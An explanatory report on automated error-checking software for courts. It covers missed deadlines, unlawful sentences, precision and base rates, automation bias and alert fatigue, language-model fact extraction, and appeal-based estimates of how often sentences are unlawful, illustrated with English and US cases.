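# Automated error checks for judges: missed deadlines, unlawful sentences and the risk of over-reliance

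## What court software checks and how its errors are counted

Automated error checks are computer programs that compare a court case or a judge's draft decision with legal limits. When the two do not match, the program raises a flag, which warns someone that the case or draft may contain an error. Most checks look for missed deadlines, such as a lawsuit filed after the time limit for suing, or for sentences longer or shorter than the law allows. Rule-based checks compare case data (dates, offence codes) with rules that people wrote in advance, such as a table of maximum sentences. Newer checks use a language model, an AI system trained on text, which can read case files and answer questions about them.

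The New Jersey Appellate Division's *LVNV Funding, LLC v. Joseph DeAngelo* (2020) is an example of a missed deadline. DeAngelo borrowed money in 2001 to buy a car, came to believe it was defective and stopped paying. LVNV Funding, which later acquired the debt, sued in July 2009. DeAngelo never answered the suit, so in February 2010 LVNV won a default judgment for $29,647.66. But the law gave creditors four years to sue, and a judge who later heard evidence found that DeAngelo had defaulted by March 2004 at the latest, which made the suit more than fifteen months late. This came out only after LVNV garnished DeAngelo's wages in 2017 and he went to court to fight the judgment. Although he had ignored the judgment for years and once pretended to be someone else, the judge set it aside and dismissed the claim, and the appeal court agreed.

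In the sentencing example, an English judge sentenced Anop Singh in May 2022 to 14 years in prison for killing a pedestrian with his car and then lying about it. The total included a 12-year term for causing the death and, to run at the same time, a 30-month term for dangerous driving, which has a maximum of 24 months. Singh's grounds of appeal did not mention the error, but the prosecution raised it in its reply. In *R v Anop Singh* (2025), the Court of Appeal called the 30-month term "unlawful" and cut it to 24 months. The total stayed at 14 years because the two terms ran at the same time.

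It takes legal skill to establish that 24 and March 2004 are the right figures to use, but not to compare 30 with 24 or count four years forward from March 2004.

### Deadlines

A procedural deadline is a time limit that the law sets for a step in a case, such as filing a claim, holding a trial or ending pretrial detention. The limit for filing a claim is usually called the limitation period, or in America the statute of limitations. To check a deadline, a program needs the event that starts the period, the length of the period, and the date of the step.

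DeAngelo's case depended on which event started the limitations period. LVNV said that a debt collector had received two $1,000 money orders from DeAngelo in November 2008. If those payments had restarted the period, the July 2009 suit would have been well within time. The judge believed DeAngelo, who denied sending them. The New Jersey Appellate Division added that a partial payment after default would not have moved the starting date. So a program that counted correctly from the latest payment in the creditor's records would have wrongly passed the claim. Calculating the expiry date for credit card debts is "a surprisingly complicated matter", according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide *Shortening the Limitations Period on Credit Card Collection Lawsuits*. The guide notes that years may pass between the default and the day the last in a chain of debt buyers acquires the account.

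An expired deadline does not always mean that the judge has made a mistake. The debtor generally has to raise the point, according to the legal information publisher Nolo, and a creditor may win on an expired debt if the debtor doesn't. California puts more of the work on the court when a debt buyer asks for a default judgment. In these cases, court staff in Los Angeles have to verify that the complaint states the date of last payment, that a sworn declaration contains evidence for that date, and that the creditor filed within four years of it (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*). Defendants rarely respond, so an expired deadline will probably go unnoticed unless the court checks.

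Courts can also allow late applications. Singh had 28 days to appeal and asked for an extension of a year and ten months. The Court of Appeal refused it for the parts of the sentence he had complained about, but granted it for the one term above the maximum. A flag on his application would have correctly identified it as late but given the wrong outcome, at least for that term.

### Unlawful sentences and unusual ones

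The statutory range is the lowest and highest sentence the law allows for an offence in given circumstances. In England and Wales, the version of the law that applies, and so the range, can depend on when the offender committed the offence, when they were convicted or when proceedings began, as the Law Commission's *The Sentencing Code* (2018) describes. The Commission is the public body that recommends law reforms there.

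An unlawful sentence is one that the court had no power to pass. A sentence can be harsh, lenient or out of line with what other judges do and still be lawful. The Law Commission distinguishes between finding on appeal that a sentence was "manifestly excessive" or "unduly lenient", which is a judgment about severity, and finding that it was wrong in law. Singh's appeal included both kinds of complaint. He argued that his 12-year term was manifestly excessive, and lost, because the judge had good reasons for a term near the top of the range. His 30-month term was unlawful, although it was only about a fifth as long.

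A sentence can be unlawful because of its type as well as its length. In *R v Billy Martin Price*, the judge passed an extended sentence, which adds a longer period of supervision after release, for possessing a prohibited firearm. The law does not permit extended sentences for that offence. Nobody criticised the length of the prison terms, and a check that compared only the number of years with a maximum would have missed the error.

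Some legislatures write the distinction into statute. Kansas law defines an "illegal sentence" as one from a court without jurisdiction, one that does not conform to the applicable statute "either in character or punishment", or one that is ambiguous about when and how the offender is to serve it. The definition is deliberately narrow, and a later change in the law does not make an earlier sentence illegal. *State v Peirano*, a Kansas case, gives the example of a trial judge who did not let a defendant argue for a lighter sentence. That may well have been unfair, but the sentence was not illegal because the court had jurisdiction and the term was within the statutory limits.

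Software can check for either kind of problem. A rule-based check is suited to unlawful sentences because it tests the decision against the law. A deviation alert flags a decision that differs from past decisions in similar cases, whether or not it breaks a rule, so a judge who receives one may have done nothing wrong. Deviation alerts can also miss real errors. If most judges in the past made the same legal mistake, a new sentence that repeats it will raise no alert.

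### Who sees the warning, and when

Some tools run only when the judge opens them. One is the Sentencing Council's *SentencingACE* (ACE stands for "avoidance of common errors"), a reference tool for the Crown Court, which handles serious criminal cases in England and Wales. It covers more than 800 offences, and judges are meant to use it after settling on a sentence, but before passing it, to check that every element is lawful. Using it is optional, whereas judges must follow the Council's sentencing guidelines unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. The Sentencing Council's *New tool for sentencers in the Crown Court* (2026) announced a simplified version that opens from a side panel next to the guidelines. This makes the tool easier to reach but does little to help a judge who is sure of the maximum but wrong, because that judge has no reason to look it up.

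An automatic flag appears whether or not the judge suspects an error. Ordinary case-management software has long offered such flags. An old list of mandatory features from the Texas Office of Court Administration (OCA) requires an alert when an event in a case "is coming due or overdue", and a prompt when a case has gone inactive. The software must also set due dates based on earlier events and let staff override them by hand. These flags appear while a case is running, but others appear when software checks a request or a draft. For example, the tool that Worledge and colleagues built reads the papers in a debt case and flags any requirement for which it finds inadequate evidence, so that court staff can check before the judge grants judgment.

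Software can also send its findings to someone other than the judge. The OCA list includes caseload and case-flow reports by court or by person, which a court manager could use to find judges with many overdue cases. A report may also cover errors or outliers in finished judgments, and in some Chinese courts alerts reach a judge's superiors. A judge can dismiss a flag that appears only on their own screen, but if the head of the court sees it too, the judge may have to explain a decision that was lawful all along.

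Mistakes get harder to fix with time. A reminder a week before a detention limit expires lets the court hold the hearing or release the detainee in time. If the court notices only after the limit, the detainee may already have spent days in custody without legal authority. Similarly, a judge can correct a draft sentence with a few keystrokes. Once a Crown Court judge has passed sentence, the "slip rule" allows a correction within 56 days, and after that someone has to appeal. The Law Commission adds that in some cases nobody may notice the error at all. Even when someone does notice, it may be too late to correct it. In Singh's case, a court official pointed out that the driving ban might also be too short, since the trial judge had not lengthened it to allow for the extra two years in prison for perverting the course of justice. The Court of Appeal left the ban unchanged because it could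 not treat an offender more severely than the trial court had.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a court runs 1,000 draft sentences through an automated check, and lawyers then review each one by hand to find out which are unlawful. The numbers here are invented.

| | Sentence is unlawful | Sentence is lawful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software raises a flag | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Software raises no flag | 10 | 912 | 922 |
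| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that contain the error (here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the software flags (40 out of 50, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the error that the software flags (38 out of 950, or 4%). Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error (40 out of 78, or about 51%).

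People easily confuse the last two. The seller of this check could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 4%, while the judges who use it find that nearly half of its warnings are wrong. The 4% is a share of all the lawful sentences, but the judges see only the flagged ones. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it falls as the error becomes rarer, even if the software doesn't change.

In the row without flags, 912 of the 922 sentences are lawful, or about 99%. A judge could use the software for months without seeing it miss anything, but the 10 unlawful sentences in that row are a fifth of all the unlawful sentences.

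Designers can usually make error-checking software more sensitive by accepting more false alarms. Hospitals face the same trade-off with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions and tests. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* notes that makers often tune such systems for high sensitivity, since a wrongly dismissed warning can do serious harm, and that this often leads to more false alarms.

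All four figures depend on what counts as an error and on whether the unit is a case or a single requirement. Worledge and colleagues separated defects that should have blocked a judgment, such as a suit outside the limitation period, from those that should only have reduced the amount and from technical faults that an amended complaint would probably cure. A base rate that includes all three will look much more alarming than one for the first group alone. When a reviewer marked a requirement "unclear", they treated it as a failure for testing their software, because the tool ought to flag anything that needs a closer look, but left it out when estimating how often the court had gone wrong. Both choices are sensible, but they give "error" two slightly different definitions within one project.

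Whether errors are counted per check or per case can matter even more. The tool checks seven requirements in each case. If a program with seven checks had a 4% false-alarm rate on each, and its errors were independent, about a quarter of entirely correct cases would get at least one false flag.

### What people do with flags

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

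An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, a judge might be about to impose a 30-month sentence for dangerous driving, an offence missing from the court's software. No flag appears, and the judge wrongly concludes that the sentence is lawful. A commission error is acting on a flag that was wrong. For example, the software might misread the date of an offence, apply an older and lower maximum, and flag a lawful sentence, which the judge then shortens. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* uses the same terms for doctors who overlook a dangerous prescription when no alert appears, or who act on a false alert. Neither error shows that the judge would have done better alone, because that depends on what the same judge would have decided without the software.

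Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. After too many false alarms, people ignore flags, including correct ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how dismissing alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook alerts that could have prevented harm. In a courthouse, a clerk's screen might list fifty overdue events every morning, forty-nine of which are hearings that took place on time but that nobody entered in the system. The clerk could learn to clear the list without reading it, and so dismiss the alert for a detainee whose detention limit has expired.

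Judges may have good reason to dismiss a flag, though, so a dismissal is not always a symptom of fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes the same point about medical alerts, which a nurse or doctor may override because the message was a duplicate or the patient was a known exception. A judge who dismisses a limitation flag after finding a valid extension of time in the file has used the software properly. To measure alert fatigue, a court therefore needs someone to go back through the cases and check how many of the dismissed flags were correct.

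## How the checks are built and when they reduce errors

A program checks a deadline the way a clerk would with a calendar. It finds the event that started the period, counts forward by the legal rule, allows for pauses and extensions, and compares the resulting date with today's. If the deadline has passed or is close, the program flags the case.

### Counting the days

Custody time limits in England and Wales show how much can go wrong in calculating a deadline. Unless the court grants more time, a defendant may spend at most 182 days in custody awaiting a Crown Court trial, according to the official note to the court rule *Application to extend a custody time limit*. The limit is 56 days for the less serious offences that only magistrates' courts can try. *Custody Time Limits*, by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), explains how to count the days. The CPS brings most prosecutions there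 and is legally responsible for monitoring the limits.

The limit runs from the day after the hearing where a court first remands the defendant, meaning that it orders them to wait in custody. If the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the limit ends on the working day before. In one of the CPS's examples, a defendant first appears on 4 February 2017. The 182nd day after that is Saturday 5 August, so the limit expires on Friday 4 August. Deadlines for filing papers often move to the next working day instead, so a programmer who reused a filing-deadline function here would get Monday 7 August, three days too late.

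Time on bail does not count towards the limit. Another CPS example begins with a remand on 2 January 2017 and a 56-day limit, which would expire on 27 February. The defendant gets bail on 6 January, having used four days (the 3rd to the 6th, since the day of release counts in full). On 9 January the defendant returns to custody for breaking the bail conditions. That day counts, because only the day of the original remand is excluded, and the expiry date moves to 1 March. The defendant gets bail again on 16 January and returns to custody on 23 January, by which point 13 days have been used. The case goes to the Crown Court the same day, so the limit becomes 182 days less those 13, and the final expiry date is 11 July.

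The program can only arrive at 11 July if someone has recorded all of those hearings. If a clerk forgets to record the bail on 6 January, the program counts days at home as days in custody and flags the case too early, which wastes some time. If nobody records the return to custody on 23 January, the program treats the defendant as still on bail, so the clock stays stopped and no flag ever appears.

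In a similar case, a lawyer's note of a hearing did not make clear that the court had remanded the defendant, and nobody discovered this for more than six months, about the length of a Crown Court custody time limit. The case was in one of the 40 files that inspectors examined for *Crown Prosecution Service handling of custody time limits* (2021), a report by HMCPSI, the official inspectorate of the CPS.

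The court can extend a custody time limit if there is good reason and the prosecution has prepared the case diligently. The CPS records a "failure" if the court refuses an extension or if nobody applies in time. HMCPSI's *Custody Time Limits* (2026) reports 43 failures in nine months under this definition. A date flag can prompt a prosecutor to apply, but it will do little to prevent a refusal if the prosecutor applies on time without having commissioned the forensic report.

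### One missing docket entry

The US federal Speedy Trial Act allows its deadline to be paused for many more reasons. A trial must begin within 70 days of the indictment or the defendant's first court appearance, whichever is later. But the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Speedy Trial* (2024) excludes time spent on pretrial motions, certain appeals, mental competency examinations and some postponements (continuances). A program would look for these events in the docket, the court's running record of a case.

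In *Henderson v. United States* (1986, published by FindLaw), the Supreme Court calculated how many days counted toward the trial deadline for defendants convicted of drug manufacturing charges. The clock started on 3 September 1980 and the trial began 789 days later, on 1 November 1982, but the Court counted only 69 of those days.

| Period | What was happening | Days that count |
|---|---|---:|
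| 3 Sept to 22 Oct 1980 | Nothing that stops the clock | 49 |
| 22 Oct to 3 Nov 1980 | Continuance (granted until 12 Nov) | 0 |
| 3 Nov 1980 to 25 Mar 1981 | Defence motion to exclude evidence awaits its hearing | 0 |
| 25 Mar 1981 to 14 Jan 1982 | Judge awaits final papers (15 Dec), then has 30 days to consider them | 0 |
| 14 Jan to 3 Feb 1982 | Nothing that certainly stops the clock | 20 |
| 3 Feb to 1 Nov 1982 | Continuances and a motion to reconsider | 0 |
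| Total | | 69 |

The word "certainly" is there because the Court didn't decide whether the motion the prosecution filed on 25 January stopped the clock. The total was below 70 either way.

Suppose the continuance of 22 October is missing from the docket. The clock then keeps running until the defence files its motion on 3 November, which adds 12 days. The program counts 81 days and flags the trial as late, although it was on time. A judge who trusted the flag might dismiss the charges, which is the penalty for a late trial if the defendant asks for dismissal.

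A misleading entry can also hide a real breach. The Act excludes the time from this kind of continuance only if the judge puts on record why postponing serves justice better than a speedy trial, and a crowded court calendar is not an acceptable reason. If the judge had postponed the trial in October because the calendar was full, the docket could still read "continued to November 12". A program that stops the clock for every continuance would then report 69 days instead of the correct 81.

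Courts can catch such problems by making the lawyers check the record. The Southern District of Florida's *Local Rule 88.5* requires the prosecution and defence to report every 21 days which excluded periods on the docket they agree on and which they dispute. A program could use the agreed periods and send the disputed ones to the judge.

### From offence to permitted sentence

A sentence check needs more facts than a deadline check, and it has to pick the right rule before it can compare the sentence with it. The Court of Appeal's *R v Corey Morgan* (2026) is a good test case. Morgan drove dangerously without insurance and had never passed a driving test. A blood test found too much alcohol and traces of cocaine and cannabis, according to a summary by the law firm Stone King, *Short prison sentences when serious is not exceptional*. The judge sent Morgan to prison for eight months.

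The eight-month sentence was unlawful, even though the maximum for dangerous driving is 24 months, as in Singh's case. A program would start by comparing the sentence with the maximum for the offence, and if it stopped there, it would miss the error.

The next step is to find the version of the law that applies. Under the *Sentencing Act 2026*, courts in England and Wales must normally suspend a prison term of 12 months or less, so that the offender stays out of prison unless they reoffend or break the conditions. This presumption applies to anyone convicted on or after 22 March 2026. Morgan was convicted 45 days later, on 6 May. Neither the parties nor the court addressed the presumption, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Presumption to Suspend Short Custodial Sentences*. The Court of Appeal later replaced the sentence with a suspended one of the same length.

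Then the program has to check for exceptions to the presumption, which Drystone Chambers' *The Sentencing Act 2026 s.1 Presumption of Suspended Sentence Order* (2026) sets out as a decision tree. The presumption does not apply if the offender is already in custody for something else, committed the offence while under a community order or similar supervision, or broke a court order by committing it. A court database might hold all of that. Another exception applies if suspending the sentence would put a particular person at significant risk of harm, but the database probably won't show this because the Act leaves it to the court's opinion.

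The court can also send someone to prison in "exceptional circumstances". St John's Buildings' *Case Summary* reports that the court in *Morgan* suggested asking whether an exception applies, then whether the right term is short enough, then whether the circumstances are exceptional. Thomas (2026), in *R v Morgan Case Summary*, adds that "commonly encountered" circumstances do not qualify. A program cannot decide whether circumstances are exceptional by looking up a code, but it can flag a short term that the judge has not suspended and for which nobody has recorded an exception or exceptional circumstances. The judge can then record a reason or suspend the sentence. That flag would probably have been enough in Morgan's case, where the problem was that nobody had mentioned the new section.

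Facts about the offender can also change the limits. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Colin Peter Evans*, a man with at least two earlier convictions for supplying class A drugs pleaded guilty to supplying them again. His earlier convictions triggered a seven-year minimum, his guilty plea reduced it by 20%, and the judge sentenced him to 2,045 days. A program that checked the sentence only against the seven-year figure would have flagged it as far too short. One that applied the discount but counted every year as 365 days would have calculated 2,044 days. Exceptional circumstances could have removed the minimum.

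Errors can also arise from the defendant's age. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Age at Conviction, Not Sentence* (2026) describes a defendant who turned 18 between conviction and sentence. The sentence was unlawful because the judge chose a type that is available only if the offender was already 18 at conviction. A program that calculated the defendant's age on the day of sentence would have made the same mistake.

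Finally, the program has to combine the counts, which are the separate charges in a case. Suppose a judge passes terms of eight months and six months. The presumption applies if the offender serves them at the same time (concurrently), but not if the offender serves them one after the other (consecutively), because the total is then 14 months. So one wrong selection on a form can produce a false flag or hide a real error. The New Mexico Courts' *District Court J&S*, a list of dos and don'ts for staff who enter judgments, warns them to be careful with this choice. It also tells them not to enter credit for the same time in custody on several counts, since that reduces the total time to serve. With 60 days' credit on each of three consecutive counts, an offender would get 180 days off for 60 days in jail. If staff type the sentence into a comment field, it won't appear in the final document.

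### When the law changes

Someone has to update the rule table before the first case that a new law affects, and keep the old rule for cases it doesn't affect. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Elaijah Sengati* (2026), a young man was convicted of possessing a prohibited firearm on 20 January 2026 and sentenced to 20 months' detention on 29 April. If the program used the date of sentence instead of the date of conviction, it would apply the new law to him by mistake. His term was too long for the new law's presumption anyway, but the program would have wrongly flagged a ten-month term.

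The same Act raised the longest term that a court can suspend from two years to three, again only for people convicted on or after 22 March. For some time, a judge sentencing two offenders on the same day may be able to suspend a 30-month term for only one of them, because of when each was convicted. The Act replaced "2 years" in the older law with a "maximum term" defined elsewhere. Mountford Chambers, a set of barristers, wonders whether this was to make later changes easier. Programmers do much the same when they store a number in one place instead of repeating it throughout the code.

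Some of the new rules depend on the date of conviction, but the Act also creates income reduction orders, which make some offenders with suspended sentences pay part of their income. These apply only if the offender committed the offence after the relevant section came fully into force. So each entry in the rule table needs a start date, an end date and a note of which event to compare with them.

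The start date isn't always obvious from the text of the law. The Act became law on 22 January but takes effect in four waves between 22 March and 2 September 2026, according to Datalaw's *Sentencing Act 2026 suspended sentence orders early release bail*. A copy of the *Sentencing Act 2026* on the government's legislation website, up to date to 10 March, still labels the presumption "prospective", meaning not yet in force. A program that imported the wording in January and ignored this label would have flagged lawful sentences for two months. But waiting for the label to disappear before writing and testing the new rule would probably have made the check late.

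Courts then work out the limits of a new rule case by case. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal held in *Khan v North of England Coachworks* that the presumption does not cover someone jailed by a civil court for contempt, in that case for breaching a freezing order. This limit is also in Thomas's summary. The programmers almost certainly could not have included it in the table in March.

Out-of-date entries have already caused mistaken releases from prison. In September 2024 the British government began releasing some prisoners after 40% of their sentence instead of 50%, but excluded certain offences, including breach of a restraining order. An Act of 2020 had replaced the old version of that offence, yet some later cases were still handled under the 1997 law. The prison system did not label those offenders as ineligible, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Incorrect early release of 37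 prisoners 'deeply regrettable', Starmer says*. It released 37 of them, and all later returned to custody, according to a government answer to Parliament, *Prisoners' Release* (2025). The list of excluded offences was correct under current law but did not cover the repealed offence that was still in the data.

Custody time limits had a similar problem during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 28 September 2020 the usual Crown Court limit rose from 182 to 238 days for new cases. The CPS could not update its case management system until 7 October, so for nine days the system produced dates based on the old limit and staff had to correct them by hand. In early 2021 the government reversed the change for young defendants, and staff had to find their cases and change them back. HMCPSI's 2021 report found no wrong dates from the nine-day gap in its sample, but found that staff had used the adult calculator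 to double-check four youth cases. Staff also praised the calculator for rejecting start dates outside the period it was made for, which is much better than applying an outdated rule without warning.

### Comparing with past sentences

A deviation alert uses a statistical model fitted to past sentences and does not need a table of laws. The model predicts a typical sentence from the offence, the offender's record and other facts. The program flags a new sentence if it differs from the prediction by more than a threshold the designers choose.

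Suppose lawful sentences for one kind of burglary average 24 months, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of six months. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the program flags anything under 12 or over 36 months. If the sentences follow a bell curve, it will flag about 5% of them even in a court that never makes a legal error. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would cut that to about 0.3%, but the program would then not flag a 40-month sentence, even if the legal maximum were 36.

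The model can also use only recorded facts. If an offender is caring for a dying parent and the data have no field for that, a judge who gives a shorter sentence for that reason will look like an outlier.

A change in the law is harder to add to a model fitted to past sentences than to a rule table, because the designers cannot simply edit a line. Sentences from before March 2026 would have included many eight-month prison terms for dangerous driving, so a model fitted to them would have had no basis for flagging Morgan's sentence. It might even have flagged the suspended sentence that replaced it. The designers can refit the model only after enough new sentences have accumulated, and some of those will contain the same error.

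Models can also fail when courts use them in places that differ from the data they were built on. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use to predict reoffending. Its designers used data from 1.5 million cases across the country. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of that in the national data, so the tool's predictions were badly wrong. Although this tool doesn't check sentences, a national model of sentencing could fail in the same way in a court with unusual cases.

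### Finding the facts in documents

Rule-based checks need facts in structured fields, but court files are mostly letters, transcripts and judgments. A language model can read these documents and fill in the fields. For Morgan, it would extract the offence, the date of conviction, the age at conviction, the length of the term and any facts relevant to the exceptions. Ordinary code can then apply the rule. A lawyer can inspect this code and test it separately from the model, whereas a model that simply answers "lawful" or "unlawful" might reach its answer without applying the rule.

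Kapoor and colleagues are sceptical about many uses of AI in law, but they think spotting errors in documents is one of the more promising. The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, already uses a simple program that flags a draft refusal if it fails to address one of the applicant's medical claims. Reviewers can easily check whether a flag is right because everything they need is in the application and the draft.

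A language model typically fails in different ways from a rule table. A judgment may give the dates of the offence, the plea, the conviction and the sentence within a few lines, and the model may choose the wrong one. It may also fill a gap with a plausible date that appears nowhere in the file. Kapoor and colleagues warned in early 2024 that language models could present invented information authoritatively. Models have improved a lot since then, but an invented date is still worse than a blank, because the software will apply the rule to it as if it were real.

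A model that copies everything accurately can still make errors if the record is false, as with the disputed payments in DeAngelo's case, or contains a simple slip. A footnote in FindLaw's text of *Henderson* gives the first running period as 3 September to "November 22", but the Court's count of 49 days fits only October 22. A program that used the footnote's date would get 80 days for this period and 100 in total.

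Small error rates also add up. If a check needs eight facts and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all eight right in only about 85% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. Not all of those mistakes change the answer. For example, it rarely matters if a conviction date is wrong by a day. Designers can reduce the damage by making the model quote the passage that supports each fact and report "not found" when there isn't one. A clerk can check a quoted line in seconds, but may need half an hour to search the whole file for a date.

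### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a court system passes 10,000 sentences, of which 2% are unlawful, and runs them all through a check that flags 90% of the unlawful sentences and 5% of the lawful ones. These numbers, and those in the rest of this section, are illustrative.

Of 10,000 sentences, 200 are unlawful. The software flags 180 of these and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 lawful sentences, which is 490. Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, so the precision is about 27%.

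In general, if b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Even if the software caught all 200 errors, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to 29%. To make half the flags correct, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.8%. If only 0.5% of sentences were unlawful and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, about one flag in twelve would be correct.

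The check might still be worthwhile, because a judge who reviews the 670 flagged sentences will find 180 of the 200 errors while rereading less than 7% of the cases. But since the other 490 flags are false alarms, the judge will also get used to the software being wrong.

### When a check reduces errors

Many of those 180 correct flags may point to errors the judge would have noticed anyway. To find out whether the check helps, we have to compare the errors that get through with and without it.

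Let v be the share of errors that the judge catches without software, and w the share of unflagged errors that the judge still catches when using it. Assume for now that the judge corrects every error that the software flags and never acts on a false flag. Without the software, the judge misses a share of 1 − v. With it, errors get through only if both the software and the judge miss them, so the check reduces missed errors only when

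(1 − s)(1 − w) < 1 − v.

Suppose a judge working alone catches 95% of errors (v) and the software flags 90% (s). Alone, the judge misses 10 of the 200 errors. The software leaves 20 unflagged, so the check helps only if the judge catches more than 10 of those, which means w must be above 50%. If the judge stays as careful as before and catches 19 of the 20, only one error gets through. If the judge relies entirely on the flags, all 20 get through, twice as many as without the software.

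The table shows how high w must be for other values.

| Judge alone catches (v) | Software flags 80% | Software flags 90% | Software flags 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | above 50% | above 0% | any value |
| 95% | above 75% | above 50% | above 0% |
| 99% | above 95% | above 90% | above 80% |

If the software is better than the judge at finding errors, it reduces missed errors even if the judge stops checking. Over-reliance is most dangerous for careful judges with mediocre software. This is a problem for a court that wants to buy one system for everyone, because the same program could help a judge who is new to criminal law but cause an experienced one to miss more errors.

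The software reduces errors only if it flags more errors that the judge would have missed than reliance on it causes the judge to miss. In the example, if the judge's ten misses are spread evenly, nine are among the 180 flagged errors and one is among the 20 unflagged ones. The software therefore prevents nine misses, and that benefit is gone if reliance on it leads the judge to miss nine unflagged errors they would otherwise have caught.

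But the misses may not be spread evenly. Software and judges can fail on the same cases, for example because the file contains the wrong date of conviction. HMCPSI's 2021 report describes a youth case in which the prosecutor wrote down the 238-day date instead of the 182-day one. The member of staff who double-checked it made the same mistake, which was only found in another check a week later. If the judge's ten misses were all among the 20 errors the software misses, the judge would already catch every error the software flags. The software would prevent no errors, and any reliance on it would do harm.

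We have assumed so far that the judge acts on every correct flag. But a judge who gets 670 flags, most of them wrong, will probably dismiss some of the correct ones too. If w is 95%, one unflagged error gets through. If the judge also dismisses nine of the 180 correct flags, or only 5%, the total is back to ten.

Then there are commission errors. If the judge changes a lawful sentence in response to just 2% of the 490 false flags, that is about ten sentences, which again cancels the gain. Some of these mistakes may be less serious than leaving an unlawful sentence in place. A judge who wrongly cuts a sentence from 30 months to 24 has at least passed a sentence that the law allows, although the victim may not see it that way. Let a be the share of correct flags that the judge acts on, c the share of false flags that the judge acts on, and k the harm of a commission error compared with that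 of a missed error. The full condition is

b[s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − w)] + (1 − b)fck < b(1 − v).

This still assumes that all missed errors are equally serious, that the judge fixes each one correctly, and that the rates stay the same over time. The last assumption is doubtful. A judge may check everything in the first month and much less after a year without noticing a mistake, so w would fall even though the software hadn't changed.

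The formula also leaves out the judge's time. If each flag takes ten minutes, 670 of them take about 112 hours. At best, the court corrects nine more errors, or one for every 12 hours of work. That may be worthwhile if the error would have kept someone in prison for an extra year, but less so if it affected a 30-month term running alongside a 12-year one. Checking can also take time away from work that prevents problems. In some parts of the CPS, managers spend up to two days a week on assurance checks for custody cases, though they mostly write reports rather than answer software flags. HMCPSI's 2026 inspection found "little correlation" between the amount of checking and any fall in failures.

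## Audits of past cases: how often courts miss legal limits

To estimate how many automated flags will be correct, a court needs to know how often its cases contain errors (the base rate). Few courts know this, because someone has to reread finished cases and decide which were wrong, and courts rarely do that unless a party appeals. The most quoted figure for unlawful sentences comes from appeals in England and Wales. The best evidence on debt judgments is a sample of case files from Los Angeles.

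### A third of sentence appeals

Robert Banks, who wrote the reference book *Banks on Sentencing*, examined 400 Court of Appeal cases from 2012. Of these, 262 were appeals against sentence, and in 95 of those (36%) the Crown Court had passed an unlawful sentence, according to *A welcome gift* (2015), a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley. Crozier's *Challenges and Opportunities in Law Reform*, which reports a talk by a Law Commissioner, gives the number as 96. But 96 out of 262 would round to 37%, so 95 is probably right.

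The Law Commission's *Sentencing* (2016), which estimates the costs and benefits of reform, gives the fullest account of the method. Banks counted a sentence only if something about it was wrong in law, and excluded those that were merely too harsh or too lenient. Singh's 30-month term would have counted, although correcting it did not change how long Singh had to serve.

The Law Commission calls the 262 cases "randomly selected" in one place and "consecutive" in another. According to a footnote, Banks took every criminal appeal numbered 1600 to 1999 in 2012, then left out conviction appeals, unpublished cases, cases without counsel and some others. The court numbers cases roughly in date order. Case 1780 dates from 12 July and case 2005 from 14 September, so the sample probably covers a few months in the middle of the year. If those months were typical, the true rate for sentence appeals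 would be between about 30% and 42%, allowing only for sampling error.

### Why the rate for all sentences is lower

The Law Commission later printed the caption "36% of sentences are unlawful" in a summary for the public. The caption is wrong because Banks looked only at sentences that had reached the Court of Appeal. The Law Commission's press release, *New Sentencing Code to help prevent unlawful sentences being handed out*, correctly limits the figure to those sentences.

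Unlawful sentences make up a larger share of the appeals that the court hears than of all sentences, because cases are filtered twice. First, a lawyer may advise against appealing a sentence that merely seems harsh, but an appeal is almost certain to succeed if the lawyer notices that the sentence is above the maximum. Second, a single judge filters the applications and is more likely to let through a clear legal error.

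According to Law Commission figures, the Crown Court passed about 88,800 sentences a year of the kind the Commission wanted to reform, and the Court of Appeal heard about 1,600 sentence appeals. If 36% of those appeals involved an unlawful sentence, as in Banks's sample, that makes about 580 a year, or 0.65% of the Crown Court sentences. This is roughly a minimum, because it assumes that every sentence that never reached the Court of Appeal was lawful. Applying the 36% rate to all 88,800 sentences would give about 32,000 unlawful sentences a year, which is hard to believe. The true figure is probably between the two, but data from appeals alone are not enough to narrow the range.

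Some kinds of error hardly ever appear in such a sample. An offender who gets less than a compulsory minimum sentence has no reason to appeal. The Attorney General can ask the Court of Appeal to review a sentence that looks unduly lenient, and the Attorney General's Office told the Law Commission informally that these reviews often reveal other legal errors. Offenders with short sentences also have less reason to appeal, since the average wait was 5.7 months and some would be released before the hearing. If the Crown Court corrects its own mistake under the slip rule, there may be nothing left to appeal. Magistrates' courts pass about 88% of the sentences in the Commission's estimate, but appeals from them go to the Crown Court, so Banks's figure is almost no guide to their error rate.

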